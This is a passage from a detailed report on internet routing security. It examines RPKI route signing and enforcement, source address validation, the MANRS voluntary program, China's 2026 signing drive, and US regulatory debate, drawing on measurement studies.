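Using the new system, Li and colleagues also found that a change to a ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to affect routes. The hijacks of Chinese carriers in June 2026 had a median length of 5.5 minutes, so a victim who signed a ROA only after an attack began would have been too late to stop most of them.

### How far Invalid routes travel

Madory used a simpler method, counting how many of the routers that report to RouteViews, a public archive, carried each route. In 2022 he concluded that being Invalid cut a route's reach by half to two-thirds. The average Invalid route appeared on 82.5 of the reporting routers that year and on 62.5 by April 2024, a fall of 24 percent. Routes that researchers deliberately keep Invalid for testing showed a similar decline, so a changing mix of routes cannot be the whole explanation. Madory attributes the decline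 mainly to the largest carriers. His averages exclude routes carried by fewer than ten routers, so they probably overstate the reach of a typical Invalid route.

A router can hold a route without sending data along it. To see where data actually went, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, collected 169.5 million traceroutes from 1,811 networks towards IPv6 prefixes with Invalid routes between April and July 2026. A traceroute lists the routers that a packet passes through.

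When no other route to the prefix existed, about a quarter of the traceroutes headed for the Invalid origin, and most of the others stopped early. To check that filtering was the reason, the researchers repeated the test for 25 prefixes after their routes had become Valid, and 91 percent of the traceroutes that had stopped early now headed for the origin. When a Valid or unsigned alternative existed, fewer than 10 percent went only towards the Invalid origin.

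Many Invalid routes are honest mistakes, such as a ROA that allows too short a prefix. When no alternative route existed, an average of 30.1 percent of networks sent data along Invalid routes that had an innocent explanation, compared with 9.7 percent for unexplained ones. Tian and colleagues suspect that operators make exceptions to keep legitimate services reachable, although the networks behind the innocent routes may simply have better connections. When an alternative existed, as it does in most hijacks, the averages were 4.5 percent for routes with an innocent explanation and 4.7 percent for unexplained ones.

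### Protection and exposure through neighbours

One carrier's decision can change where many other networks' data goes. In late April 2026, the carrier Angola Cables apparently tightened its enforcement for IPv6. Tian and colleagues tracked 438 prefixes that their Invalid origins kept announcing. Before the change, 45.4 percent of the prefixes observed through Angola Cables had at least some traffic heading to an Invalid origin. The share fell to 20.1 percent the next day and averaged 5.0 percent after 6 May. The study had no separate comparison group, but the sudden drop and the unchanged announcements make another cause unlikely.

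Neighbours can also undo a network's own precautions, as South did when it diverted data that the school had sent along the genuine route. Tian and colleagues found this happening at Telecom Italia Sparkle. Sparkle had a Valid route to a large block of addresses held by a network called APROSVA, and an Invalid route to a small part of that block from APROSVA's own provider, Telconet Ecuador. The Valid route appeared in 259 networks and the Invalid one in only 55, but much of the traffic passed through Sparkle, which used the Invalid route because it was more specific. For this prefix and two similar ones, more than half of the traceroutes went towards the Invalid origin. Another 27 to 38 percent showed signs of both routes, and nearly all of these started on the Valid route before being diverted.

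This was probably not an attack, but a hijacker could use the same opening. Sparkle reportedly started rejecting Invalid routes in February, four months before this measurement, so its filtering may have exempted some customers or not yet covered IPv6.

*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, 2026) calls such an attack stealthy because the enforcing network has no sign of the diversion. Tian and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the networks that APNIC rates as filtering more than 99 percent of Invalid routes still sent data to Invalid origins when no alternative existed.

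Tests with ordinary prefixes can also miss exceptions, so a carrier could reject every Invalid /24 in a researcher's test and still accept other false routes. An exception for requests to drop traffic let through the false 1.1.1.1 route in 2024. Herdes (2026), in the talk *False immunity*, warned operators that some networks also exempt very long prefixes for traffic management. In the case behind the talk, according to the networking blog Router Jockey, the large carrier Lumen accepted another false route to 1.1.1.1 from Egypt and passed it on to its customers.

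The IETF draft standard *ROV_TAG* (2026) would let networks publish a signed statement that they enforce. This could help others choose safer neighbours, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, not that it is true.

### Forged source addresses

Researchers know more about how to persuade networks to adopt a related safeguard, *source address validation*, than about how to persuade them to enforce. A network that uses it discards any packet its users send with a source address that does not belong on that network. Without this check, an attacker can send requests to thousands of servers with a victim's address as the source, and the replies flood the victim. Source address validation protects other people's networks, much as filtering customers' announcements does, and has been recommended practice since about 2000.

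Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, analysed tests by volunteers who had installed Spoofer. This program sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers, which record the ones that arrive. In the year to August 2019, 25.2 percent of the networks tested allowed forged IPv4 packets to leave from at least one prefix.

Luckie and colleagues saw no general improvement since 2006. On comparable tests, the share of networks with a gap rose from 20.4 to 30.5 percent, while the share of prefixes with one fell from 18.3 to 14.9 percent. The volunteers were not a random sample, and repeated testing increases the chance of finding a gap in a large network.

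The volunteers also tested whether networks block packets that arrive from outside but claim to come from inside. This filtering protects the network that does it, yet 67 percent of networks had at least one prefix without it. The burden of helping others therefore cannot be the only reason operators neglect such filters.

### Private notices and public lists

The Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, and stopped sending them in December 2018. From April 2018 it also named such networks every month on operators' public mailing lists, eventually on 20 lists covering 62 countries.

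Luckie and colleagues counted 587 cases in which a later test showed that a network had closed a gap. These repairs did not increase after bursts of private emails or decrease when the emails stopped. Repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month after the public lists began. In Brazil, 21 percent of the networks with a gap made a repair in the year before the lists, and 31 percent did in the year after. In the United States, the share rose from 16 to 24 percent.

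The researchers had no comparison group of networks they had left alone, so this apparent success for public naming may have other explanations. Brazil was also running a training program at the time. The lists may also have led more operators to run the test, which would reveal more repairs even if operators were not making more of them. Most gaps stayed open anyway. The project found signs of repair in only 352 blocks of 256 addresses and no sign in 4,480.

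Luckie and colleagues also checked members of MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a voluntary program that asks networks to commit to good routing practice. In tests that members had probably run themselves, 11.1 percent of their networks let forged packets out. In tests more likely run by visitors, 25.0 percent did, close to the 22.0 percent for networks in general. Members may have tested the parts of their networks that they knew would pass. The comparison with other networks is rough because members choose to join and may differ in size and type.

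Another comparison involved 22 campus network grants from the US National Science Foundation, whose calls for proposals encouraged source address validation and use of the Spoofer test. Only four winners ran the test while preparing their applications, and three still had gaps in 2019. Of ten comparison institutions with political science grants, two ran the test in the same period and none showed a gap. These groups are far too small to rule out an effect, and the grants were not assigned at random.

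### A randomised trial

Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, ran the only one of these persuasion studies with a randomised control group. They scanned the internet for misconfigured devices that revealed missing source address validation, and identified 2,320 operators. They emailed some privately in October 2020, and again in December if the operators had not acted. They contacted others through national security response teams or public mailing lists, and did not contact a control group of 345.

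Some messages added a sentence saying that 75 percent of operators already used the safeguard. Others pointed out that the recipient benefited from other networks' filters and should return the favour. By the end of February 2021, the results for private emails and response teams together were almost identical to those for the control group:

| Message | Operators | Share that appeared to fix the problem |
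|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 32.5% |
| Plain notice | 637 | 32.3% |
| Notice with an appeal to return the favour | 539 | 32.5% |
| Notice saying that most operators comply | 472 | 31.8% |

Nearly a third of the operators who received no message seemed to fix the problem within five months. Researchers without a control group could easily have credited those repairs to their emails. Some of the devices had only been switched off, which also removed them from the scans. This error should affect all groups about equally, but it makes a small effect harder to detect.

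The trial is less conclusive about public naming. Brazilian operators named on a mailing list did better than the control group (p = 0.049), but the trial made so many comparisons that one such result could well be chance. In a model covering all countries, named operators fixed the problem at 1.25 times the rate of the control group, with a plausible range from 0.98 to 1.62, so public naming may have no effect or a fairly useful one. Outside Brazil, the researchers had to assign whole countries to the mailing lists, which weakens the comparison. The Spoofer project also kept naming networks during the trial, so the trial could not show what would happen without any public naming.

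A survey of the operators suggests why the notices failed. Ninety percent of respondents already knew that they lacked the safeguard. Thirty percent said they had not installed it because they lacked the technical knowledge, 30 percent because they lacked time, and 18 percent because they feared outages or slower service. Only 32 people answered, fewer than 2 percent of those contacted. If they are typical, most notices contained information the operators already had and did not make the work easier. Luckie and colleagues had concluded that the remaining networks would probably act only if manufacturers switched the safeguard on by default.

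Imposing consequences may work better than sending messages. Lone and colleagues mention a provider that dropped its customers' Invalid routes, after which the owners corrected their ROAs. They also cite a study in which internet providers quarantined customers whose devices attackers could use against others. About 87 percent of those customers fixed the problem, although it posed no risk to the customers themselves and they could easily have left the quarantine without fixing it.

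## What the voluntary program MANRS achieved

The notices and public lists in those studies reached operators after someone had found a gap in their networks. MANRS asks operators to commit to good practice in advance, and those that pass an audit may use its logo. Members sign more of their routes than other networks do, but many may already have been more careful before they joined. There is also little sign that MANRS acts against members that break their commitments.

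### From nine operators to 1,300 participants

The non-profit Internet Society launched MANRS in November 2014. *New MANRS Initiative Aims to Improve Security of Internet Routing* (York) lists nine operators that had already signed up, including Comcast, Level 3 and NTT. They agreed to filter out false routes, block traffic with forged source addresses, stay reachable for other operators, and publish the data that others need to check their routes. One stated aim was to show that the industry could deal with routing security itself.

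MANRS later added programs for other kinds of organisation. In April 2018 it opened one for internet exchanges, the sites where many networks connect. *Internet exchange points team up to bring better MANRS to the internet* (Lee, 2026) lists ten founding exchanges, out of about 630 worldwide. MANRS added a program for cloud providers and content delivery networks in 2020. By October 2021 it also had one for equipment manufacturers (CircleID, *Want to Help Guide the Future of the MANRS Routing Security Initiative*, 2021).

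MANRS had 13 member operators in 2014. IT-Online reported 42 after two years, and The Register's *Mind your MANRS* reported just over 200 in 2019. *MANRS Update* (Meynell, 2023) counted 838 operators, 111 exchanges, 26 cloud and content companies and 6 manufacturers in May 2023. By June 2026 there were more than 1,300 participants of all kinds, though MANRS (2026) acknowledged that monthly growth had flattened.

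If each of the 1,300 participants ran one network, together they would run about 1.5 percent of the nearly 88,000 networks on the internet in July 2026. This figure is rough because some operators run several networks, and some participants are manufacturers or exchanges, which do not carry traffic across the internet as operators do.

Members' share of addresses is much larger. They announced roughly 18 percent of IPv4 addresses in May 2022, as implied by the ROA figures for members and non-members in *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022). China Telecom alone added 4.0 percent when it joined in 2020. A recruitment drive in Brazil helped bring in well over a hundred networks, but these added only about 0.24 percent.

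### What members promise

MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* (2021) sets out the rules for operators. Despite the promises of 2014, it only recommends that they block forged source addresses, although MANRS requires cloud providers to do so.

| Practice | Status for operators | What MANRS asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Compulsory | Check that customers hold the addresses they announce |
| Coordination | Compulsory | Keep contact details current and answer a test email within 72 hours |
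| Registering routes | Compulsory | List all prefixes in a public routing registry, or sign ROAs for them; keep at least 90 percent registered after joining |
| Blocking forged source addresses | Recommended | Install the safeguard and run the Spoofer test on at least two parts of the network |
| Signing ROAs | Recommended | Sign every prefix the operator intends to announce |

An operator can therefore meet every compulsory commitment without signing an ROA, because an entry in one of the older, less reliable registries is enough. The operator also does not have to reject Invalid routes from its peers. In July 2024, the steering committee discussed changing the status of the ROA recommendation (López-Aguilar, 2024, *MANRS Steering Committee Meeting #22*).

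Applicants describe how they build their filters, how often they update them and how they verify what their customers hold. MANRS staff then check the application against public data. Each network must have been visible for at least three months and have announced no false routes in that time. An operator with several networks can join if at least half of them conform.

Outsiders can check registry entries, but they must rely on an operator's own account of much of its filtering. MANRS (2023) described conformance as "largely self-declared, although checked upon application". Organisations also choose which of their networks to enrol. In 2022, 70 percent of participating organisations had enrolled all their networks, while 117 announced some of their addresses from networks outside the program.

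### How many members kept their promises

Du and colleagues compared the routes of networks listed as members on 1 May 2022, taken from public archives, with ROAs and registry entries. They studied registering and filtering, whose effects outsiders can observe. A route conformed if a ROA made it Valid or if a registry entry named the right origin, even if the entry was for a larger block. A route broke the rules if it was Invalid, or if it had no ROA and contradicted the registry.

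Most members met the registration requirement. Operator networks had to register at least 90 percent of their routes, and 810 of 849 (95 percent) did. The other 39 belonged to 15 organisations, and one large provider ran 24 of the 39 networks. Cloud networks had to register all their routes. Of the 21 cloud networks, 18 did so, and the other three had each registered more than 98 percent.

MANRS sets no numerical threshold for filtering, so Du and colleagues chose a strict one. A network conformed only if it passed on no rule-breaking route from a direct customer. Just over 83 percent of member networks met this standard, but the result depended heavily on size:

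| Size of member network | Members | Passed on customers' routes | Of these, fully conformant | Conformant overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 customer networks) | 451 | 104 | 101 (97%) | 448 (99%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 319 | 307 | 200 (65%) | 212 (66%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The last column includes 359 networks that passed on no customer routes and so could not fail. Of the other 435 networks, 301 (69 percent) conformed.

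None of the large networks passed the test, but it is hard for them to pass, because a carrier with hundreds of customers fails if a single mistake by one customer gets through. At the median large member, 2.5 percent of the customer routes it passed on broke the rules, and every large member stayed below 15 percent. The worst large non-member reached 41.4 percent.

Du's update in APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023) gives similar results. In November 2022, 84.9 percent of networks met the filtering standard and 95.9 percent met the registration standard. The few networks that failed on filtering accounted for 96.7 percent of the address space that members passed on, but only 1.5 percent of that space was wrongly registered.

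The researchers also contacted six organisations that had missed the registration standard. More than half of the mismatches they examined were between networks of the same organisation or between a provider and its customer, which suggests poor record-keeping more than abuse. Five organisations replied, and two soon corrected their routes. Two operators blamed complicated business relationships and outdated equipment. MANRS had been sending its members private monthly conformance reports, but two of the five contacts did not know about them, and the other three wanted more practical detail.

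### Members compared with other networks

Members were clearly ahead in signing ROAs. They were less clearly ahead in filtering.

| May 2022 | Members | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Announced IPv4 addresses with a ROA | 58% | 30% |
| Small networks whose own routes were all Valid | 61% | 25% |
| Medium networks whose own routes were all Valid | 41% | 24% |
| Large networks whose own routes were all Valid | 13% | 6% |
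| Medium networks that passed on no Invalid routes | 91% | 92% |
| Large networks that passed on no Invalid routes | 46% | 36% |

The percentages for large members come from only 24 networks, so Du and colleagues also estimated which routes relied more on members than on other networks to carry them. About a third of Valid and unsigned routes did, but only 14 percent of Invalid ones, so members as a group probably filter better than other networks. The method can overstate a member's filtering, because another network on the path may have discarded the route before it reached the member.

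*Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018), which tested how networks treat deliberately altered paths, also found signs of stricter filtering among members.

The results for blocking forged source addresses are worse. Luckie and colleagues had found that members did about as badly as other networks when visitors ran the test. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that in 2023 carried packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Of these, 359 were members, roughly a third of all member networks at the time. Membership is therefore not a reliable sign that a network blocks forged addresses, a practice that MANRS recommends but does not require for most members. The figures do not prove that members do worse than similar networks, because large carriers have more paths crossing them and so are more likely to show up in such measurements.

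### Were members better before they joined?

To pass the audit, a network must already have registered its prefixes and gone three months without a false announcement, so new members would outperform the average network even if joining changed nothing. Researchers call this *selection*, as opposed to an *effect* of membership.

The data contain several signs of selection. Members' largest lead is in ROAs, which MANRS does not require. Du and colleagues attribute much of the rise in members' ROA coverage after 2020 to companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare joining through the cloud program. Cloudflare was already signing routes in June 2019, so it could raise the members' average by joining, without changing its own practices.

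MANRS membership also did not lead China Telecom to sign ROAs. Kentik found that in April 2026, more than five years after the company joined, China's national registry had published only four ROA entries for China Telecom's main network. The number reached 2,768 by July, during the national signing drive.

MANRS may still have caused some of the members' lead. An operator may clean up its records to pass the audit, and in a study that begins on the day of joining, this improvement would look like selection.

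A better study would follow each network from well before it applied to join. Suppose future members had ROAs for 50 percent of their prefixes two years before joining and 62 percent two years after, while other networks went from 20 to 30 percent over the same period. Members would end up 32 points ahead, but they would have gained only 2 points more than the others. The Internet Society has already given Du and colleagues the joining dates that such a study needs.

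Even this design could mislead, because a newly hired security engineer might persuade a company both to join MANRS and to sign its routes. MANRS could solve that problem by choosing 1,000 of 2,000 eligible networks at random and offering them help with applying. If 150 of the invited networks joined and only 50 of the others did, the invitation would have brought in about 100 extra members. If 20 more networks then signed their routes in the invited group than in the other group, joining would have led about one in five of those extra members to sign, provided the invitation affected signing only by getting networks to join. A difference of 20 could easily be chance, so a real trial would need many more networks or a more persuasive offer. The trial by Lone and colleagues shows that researchers can randomise contact with operators on this scale.

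Without such a study, people tend to credit MANRS too readily. The Register wrote that routing incidents fell from 14,000 in 2017 to 12,000 in 2018 "thanks in large part to MANRS". But only 38 percent of the 2017 incidents were leaks or hijacks, and MANRS had only about 200 operators shortly afterwards.

#### China Telecom's quiet years

The best-known success story is also about China Telecom. Kentik counts several major leaks involving China Telecom between April 2010 and 2019, but none involving any Chinese carrier since China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020. Kentik infers that many of the earlier incidents were probably accidents that better safeguards could have prevented.

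This suggests that MANRS may have helped, since it requires filtering and better filters could well have stopped such leaks. But by 2019 the company's repeated errors had probably begun to worry governments, as The Register noted, so it may have tightened its filters in response and joined MANRS to publicise the change. Other large carriers also began to reject Invalid routes around the same time, which would have contained some of the company's mistakes, though not leaks that kept the true origin.

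The quiet years could also be due to chance. If there had been four major leaks in nine years and they came at random, a gap of more than five and a half years would occur about 8 percent of the time. A comparison with similar carriers that did not join, or a record of when China Telecom changed its filters, would be better evidence than the quiet years alone.

### Scores, suspension and removal

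MANRS can publish a member's score, suspend the member or remove it from the program. The scores come from the MANRS Observatory, a website launched in 2019 that rates each network on each practice as Ready, Aspiring (minor improvements needed) or Lagging (non-compliant). At first the public could see only figures for whole countries, while members could see one another's results. The Internet Society hoped this would create peer pressure without public shaming.

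In July 2023 MANRS began publishing individual scores. Members had a week to review them and could appeal. They could also opt out, which weakens the sanction for members with poor scores.

The scores also left out filtering, the promise that matters most to other networks. As late as November 2023, MANRS considered its filtering data too inaccurate to publish. Meynell explains that registries sometimes mark addresses as reserved because the holder has not paid a bill or cannot be reached. The Observatory then counted the holder's genuine routes as false, and such cases made up 40 percent of recorded incidents.

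Under the 2021 rules, MANRS can suspend an operator that ignores a contact check for 72 hours, fails to explain an incident within 72 hours, or leaves more than a tenth of its routes unregistered for three months. If the operator has not made the required repairs after six months, MANRS can remove it. The operator then loses the logo and cannot reapply for a year. The rules mention "persistent non-conformance" in general, but set no threshold at which poor filtering leads to suspension.

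It is unclear how often MANRS has used these powers. Du and colleagues found 35 operator networks below the registration threshold in every weekly snapshot from February to May 2022, a period about long enough to justify suspension, though MANRS may have granted some of them exceptions. A year later, Meynell still listed how to treat failing members among the decisions to be made.

The steering committee's July 2024 minutes record no suspension or removal of a member, and neither do López-Aguilar's *MANRS Steering Committee Meeting #23* (2024) and *MANRS Steering Committee Meeting #24* (2025). Three meetings are weak evidence, especially if the committee handles such cases confidentially. But a member looking for a recent example of punishment would have had trouble finding one.

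The Community Charter of MANRS (2025) gave the power to suspend and remove members to the secretariat, the staff who run the program. The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has provided the secretariat since 2024. Members can appeal to the steering committee, elect up to nine of its eleven members, and vote on the rules. Their control gives operators a reason to trust the program, but it makes strict enforcement less likely.

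### Strict rules or many members

Strict rules would make membership a more reliable sign of good practice, but they would drive some members out. If MANRS had expelled every network that passed on even one bad customer route in May 2022, it would have lost all 24 of its large carriers. With a tolerance of 2.5 percent, about half of them could have stayed. With a tolerance of 15 percent, all of them could have stayed, but membership would then be a weak sign of how well a carrier filters.

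Losing large carriers would be harmful, because their filters protect the most other networks. Andrei Robachevsky of the Global Cyber Alliance defends the current strictness of the rules on similar grounds. He told the June 2026 meeting that MANRS is meant to be a baseline, and that incidents would fall significantly if most networks met it.

That argument assumes that networks improve to join. If most applicants already meet the baseline, a longer membership list does not make routing safer. MANRS is also still very far from covering most networks after almost 12 years, even though its rules are undemanding.

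Separate tiers could ease the tension between strict requirements and open membership. In September 2022, Robachevsky's *Call for Working Group Participation* invited volunteers to design MANRS+, a second tier with stricter requirements and auditing. Careful carriers could then prove that they exceeded the baseline, while ordinary membership stayed open to others. But thorough audits cost money, and in 2023 the Internet Society, which had funded MANRS for eight years, was already asking participants to contribute.

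In a survey that MANRS opened in January 2026, members who responded found the rules broadly fit for purpose and wanted clearer wording and stronger auditing rather than a higher standard, according to MANRS's *Community Survey Results*. They slightly preferred letting members that do not conform leave voluntarily or stay on the list with possible bad publicity, rather than suspending them after a grace period. The option they preferred is milder than the rules already in force.

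Only 38 people answered, and most of them represented organisations that the sanctions would apply to. Customers who rely on the logo might have answered differently.

The steering committee opened a review of the operators' rules in April 2026. MANRS's *Call to Action* (2026) asked the working group to make the rules clearer and easier to measure while "supporting broader adoption", so a much stricter standard seems unlikely. More than 20 experts joined and aimed to finish a draft for comment by the end of September. A measurable standard for filtering would be the most useful change, since the current rules include no number for auditors to apply.

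MANRS is also planning a fifth program, for enterprises such as banks and hospitals. It builds on the MANRS+ requirements and would set out what these companies should demand from their internet and cloud providers, which could create the customer demand that Huston found missing. Many large companies have yet to secure their own routes. MANRS found that ROA coverage was mostly lagging among Fortune 500 firms in finance, health and car-making. In June 2026 the secretariat was still looking for security and risk managers from outside the telecommunications industry to help write the requirements.

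## Where registries, governments and large customers applied pressure

MANRS can punish an operator only by withdrawing the MANRS logo. Registries, governments and large customers can apply stronger pressure, at least to the networks within their reach. Signing rose fastest in China, where the national registry organised it. The large American carriers began to enforce without being legally required to.

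### China's signing drive

In April 2025, China held 8.9 percent of all announced IPv4 addresses, but ROAs covered only 3.23 percent of China's share. Gouda and colleagues blamed a lack of incentives from the government and the domestic market. Coverage was still only 4 percent in April 2026, but it reached 81 percent by July. According to Kentik, this raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55 to 77 percent.

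The ROAs came from CNNIC, the national registry, which hands out addresses within China. One ROA can contain many entries, each linking a prefix to a network. Kentik found 2,336 entries in CNNIC's records on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July, and the number of networks listed rose from 290 to 806. Ten networks accounted for about half of the growth in entries. Nine belong to China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the tenth belongs to Tencent's cloud business. China Mobile's backbone went from 100 entries to 20,761, nearly all in a single ROA.

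It is not publicly known whether anyone ordered this. As part of the preparations, CNNIC held a forum on routing security in October 2025 and published its *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), which it wrote with China Mobile and the research institutes of the other two carriers. It also ran a test across several networks and trained more than 400 people that year. In December all three carriers were planning to extend their use of RPKI, according to APNIC's *Strengthening regional cooperation for an open and interoperable Internet*, published after APNIC met them.

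In the guide, CNNIC treats signing as every address holder's responsibility but lets each network decide whether to enforce. It appeals to national security and "network sovereignty", and warns that networks without RPKI may one day be marginalised abroad. That danger is still remote, because other networks accept unsigned routes.

The government did not publish a policy until August 2026. *Driving High-quality Development of Internet Fundamental Resources* (Tang, 2026) describes a guideline from four departments, including the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The guideline lists RPKI among the technologies whose bottlenecks national research programs should tackle. Most of the ROAs were already in place by then, so the guideline cannot have started the drive, although officials may have given instructions earlier in private. The hijacks of Chinese carriers began on 10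 June, which was also too late to have started the drive.

The most likely explanation is that bodies the state already controls decided together. The three carriers are state-owned and CNNIC answers to the Cyberspace Administration, so they would hardly have needed a decree. Without some coordination, three rivals would be unlikely to sign most of their routes within the same few months. China is therefore weak evidence for what a formal mandate can do, and it is also not an example of networks acting without authority.

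The drive also did only half of the job. Kentik's figures measure signing, but Chinese users are protected only if their own carriers or those upstream enforce. Signing also could not stop the forged paths that BGPKIT traced from July. In October, CGTN's *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026) reported that attackers outside China had redirected users in several provinces by hijacking routing and address data.

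### Neighbours with other records

South Korea has some of the world's most advanced networks and, like China, a national registry, yet Kentik puts its ROA coverage at nearly zero. North Korea has reached 100 percent, but it announces only four routes.

North Korea suffered a national outage because of a misconfiguration while it was introducing a ROA for the four routes. Most likely, the ROA made the country's genuine routes Invalid, and networks abroad that enforce validation rejected them. Those networks would have accepted the routes if the country had not signed them at all.

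Wealth and form of government don't explain who signs ROAs in East Asia. In late 2025, 96.4 percent of Mongolia's IPv4 addresses and 94.7 percent of Taiwan's were Valid under ROAs, according to figures presented at PacNOG, a meeting of Pacific network operators. The share for East Asia as a whole was about 31 percent, because China has a low share and so many of the region's addresses.

APNIC measured coverage in Southeast Asia at 92.4 percent by early 2026, up about 12 points from a year earlier. In Indonesia, coverage rose from 66 to 90 percent, and APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025) credits coordinated technical work for the rise. The national registry organised that work with a large internet exchange, according to APNIC's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026), and it included rejecting Invalid routes on a large scale. An exchange that rejects Invalid routes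 gives its members a strong reason to keep their records correct, because they lose traffic if they make a mistake.

A national registry is not enough by itself, as South Korea shows. In China and Indonesia, the registry also had partners that carried much of the country's traffic. Two countries are too few to show that these partners made the difference, but it is plausible because the registry knows who holds the addresses and the carriers know how those addresses are used.

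### The United States: an inquiry, a proposal and a roadmap

In February 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, opened an inquiry into whether it should intervene in routing security. The Department of Homeland Security urged it to act, as did the Defense and Justice departments in a joint filing (Clark, Testart and colleagues, *A path forward*, 2024).

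The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such matters, objected that authoritarian governments want states to control the internet's standards, and that FCC rules "could set a damaging precedent in support of international Internet regulation". Douglas Sicker, who heads the Broadband Internet Technical Advisory Group, an industry body, quoted this with approval in CyberScoop's *Regulation won’t fix internet routing security*. His group feared that rules would lock operators into outdated methods, because engineers often discover problems only when they deploy a standard widely. Sicker wanted the government to set goals without prescribing technologies, and to pay for long-term monitoring of the routing system.

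Both objections date from 2022. The FCC proposed a rule anyway in 2024. It would require internet providers to draw up plans for more signing and enforcing, which is milder than ordering them to reject particular routes.

In September 2024 the White House published a roadmap that recommended RPKI for all American networks and called it "mature" and ready to use. The roadmap gave three reasons for slow adoption: decision makers did not understand the risks, operators had other priorities, and the registries' procedures put organisations off.

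Neither the roadmap nor the 2025 federal guidance required private companies to do anything. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the FCC still intends to turn its proposal into a rule.

The government has also been slow to secure its own networks. The Defense Department, which had asked the FCC to act in 2022, still held some of the largest unsigned blocks in April 2025.

### Do mandates help?

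The case for a mandate is the one Huston considered, that it would make rivals pay too. Clark and colleagues add that voluntary efforts have gone on for more than a decade. A comparison of three countries suggests, however, that pressure from above does more for signing than for enforcing:

| Country | Signing | Enforcing | Who pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4% to 81%, April to July 2026 | Under 10%, May 2024 | National registry and state-owned carriers |
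| Indonesia | 66% to 90%, by late 2025 | Rejection of Invalid routes on a large scale | National registry and an exchange |
| United States | 38% in ARIN's region, May 2024 | Over 50%, May 2024 | Mainly the carriers themselves |

The enforcement figures for China and the United States come from tests by APNIC, which Clark and colleagues cite. APNIC switches a prefix between Valid and Invalid every few days and checks whether users can still reach it when it is Invalid. A user counts as protected even if only their provider's provider enforces, so enforcement by a few large carriers can produce a high national figure. That probably happened in the United States. The Chinese figure predates the signing drive, and enforcement there may have grown since.

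A regulator would also find it easier to demand signing than enforcing, because signing is much easier to check. But a signed record does not guarantee protection. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, dispute the White House's description of the system as mature. In one of their examples, Amazon's certificates contained a field that the standards neither required nor forbade. Three of the four main programs that networks use to check RPKI records ignored the field. The fourth, Fort, rejected the records, which left more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes open to hijacking in any network that relied on Fort. An inspector who checked only whether Amazon had signed and those networks were enforcing might well have passed both.

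Schulmann and colleagues also found conflicts among the roughly 40 standards that define RPKI, and many vulnerabilities in the software. They want the roadmap to also cover these faults and deliberate attacks on RPKI itself, but they do not conclude that governments should stop promoting RPKI.

Sicker's worry about outdated methods looks better founded now than it did in 2022. A rule from that year would probably have centred on origin validation, which attackers got around in 2026 by forging paths. A duty to filter customers' announcements would have remained more useful, since a good filter stops both forged origins and forged paths. The NTIA's argument about precedent is less convincing, because China organised its drive through its own registry and carriers without needing an American rule as a precedent.

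### Customers and suppliers that insist

A large company can demand security from its business partners without regulating anyone else. In the clearest case, Amazon and Google require customers to sign the addresses they bring to the cloud. The cloud provider will announce the customer's prefix from its own network, so the customer's ROA has to name that network as an origin. CNNIC likewise advises Chinese companies that hire a firm to absorb floods of hostile traffic to name that firm's network in their ROAs, because the firm may need to announce their prefixes during an attack.

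This requirement avoids the early adopter's problem because the customer gets the service it wants immediately, even if no other network enforces. The cloud provider gets evidence that the customer controls the addresses, since a stranger could not ordinarily have published the ROA. But the requirement covers only the addresses the customer brings, so a university could sign one small block for its cloud servers and leave the rest of its network as it was.

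The content of a ROA also matters, as Amazon's experience shows. According to Clark and colleagues, earlier hijacks had led the company to sign most of its address blocks. In August 2022 an attacker still hijacked an Amazon /24 that hosted a cryptocurrency service. Amazon's ROAs allowed several networks to originate the block and allowed longer prefixes than necessary, and the attacker used a false entry in a public routing registry to get carriers to accept the route. A contract that only requires a ROA to exist would not address this weakness.

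Buyers could put similar pressure on their internet providers. CNNIC advises businesses to ask their provider whether it enforces, and to press it to sign the addresses they use. A government could write both demands into its purchasing contracts. This would bind only suppliers that want its business, and so avoid much of the argument about regulation. But the buyer would still need a way to check the provider's answer, and would have to be an important customer, because a provider is unlikely to change its routers for a small one.

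### When the certificate authority is wrong

When a company signs its routes, it gives the registries more influence over whether other networks accept those routes. The certificates form a tree, with a regional registry at the top, sometimes a national one such as CNNIC below it, and the address holders beneath. The IETF's *RPKI Terminology* (2025) explains that when an authority revokes a certificate, it also invalidates everything issued under it.

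Suppose a court orders the registry to act against the clinic from the first example. The registry could take either of two steps:

- **Revoke the clinic's certificate.** The clinic's ROA then disappears. If no other ROA covers the prefix, its route becomes NotFound and other networks still accept it, so the clinic loses its protection but stays online.
- **Publish a replacement ROA that names a different network.** The clinic's genuine route is now Invalid, and every enforcing network rejects it. The registry could also name AS 0, a reserved number which means that nobody may announce the prefix.

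Revoking the clinic's ROA would do as much harm as a false record if someone else's ROA still covered a larger block containing the clinic's prefix. Cooper and colleagues warned about such powers in 2013, when few networks rejected invalid routes and an order to use them would have done little damage. The same order would now cut the clinic off from much of the internet.

One legitimate use of records that name AS 0 is to stop hijackers from announcing idle addresses. CNNIC had one such record in April 2026 and 439 in July. An error in one of them could take a live prefix offline in every country where networks enforce them. The Chinese government could already order its state-owned carriers to withdraw a route. RPKI also lets it affect routes that a private or foreign company announces from elsewhere, if the addresses came through CNNIC.

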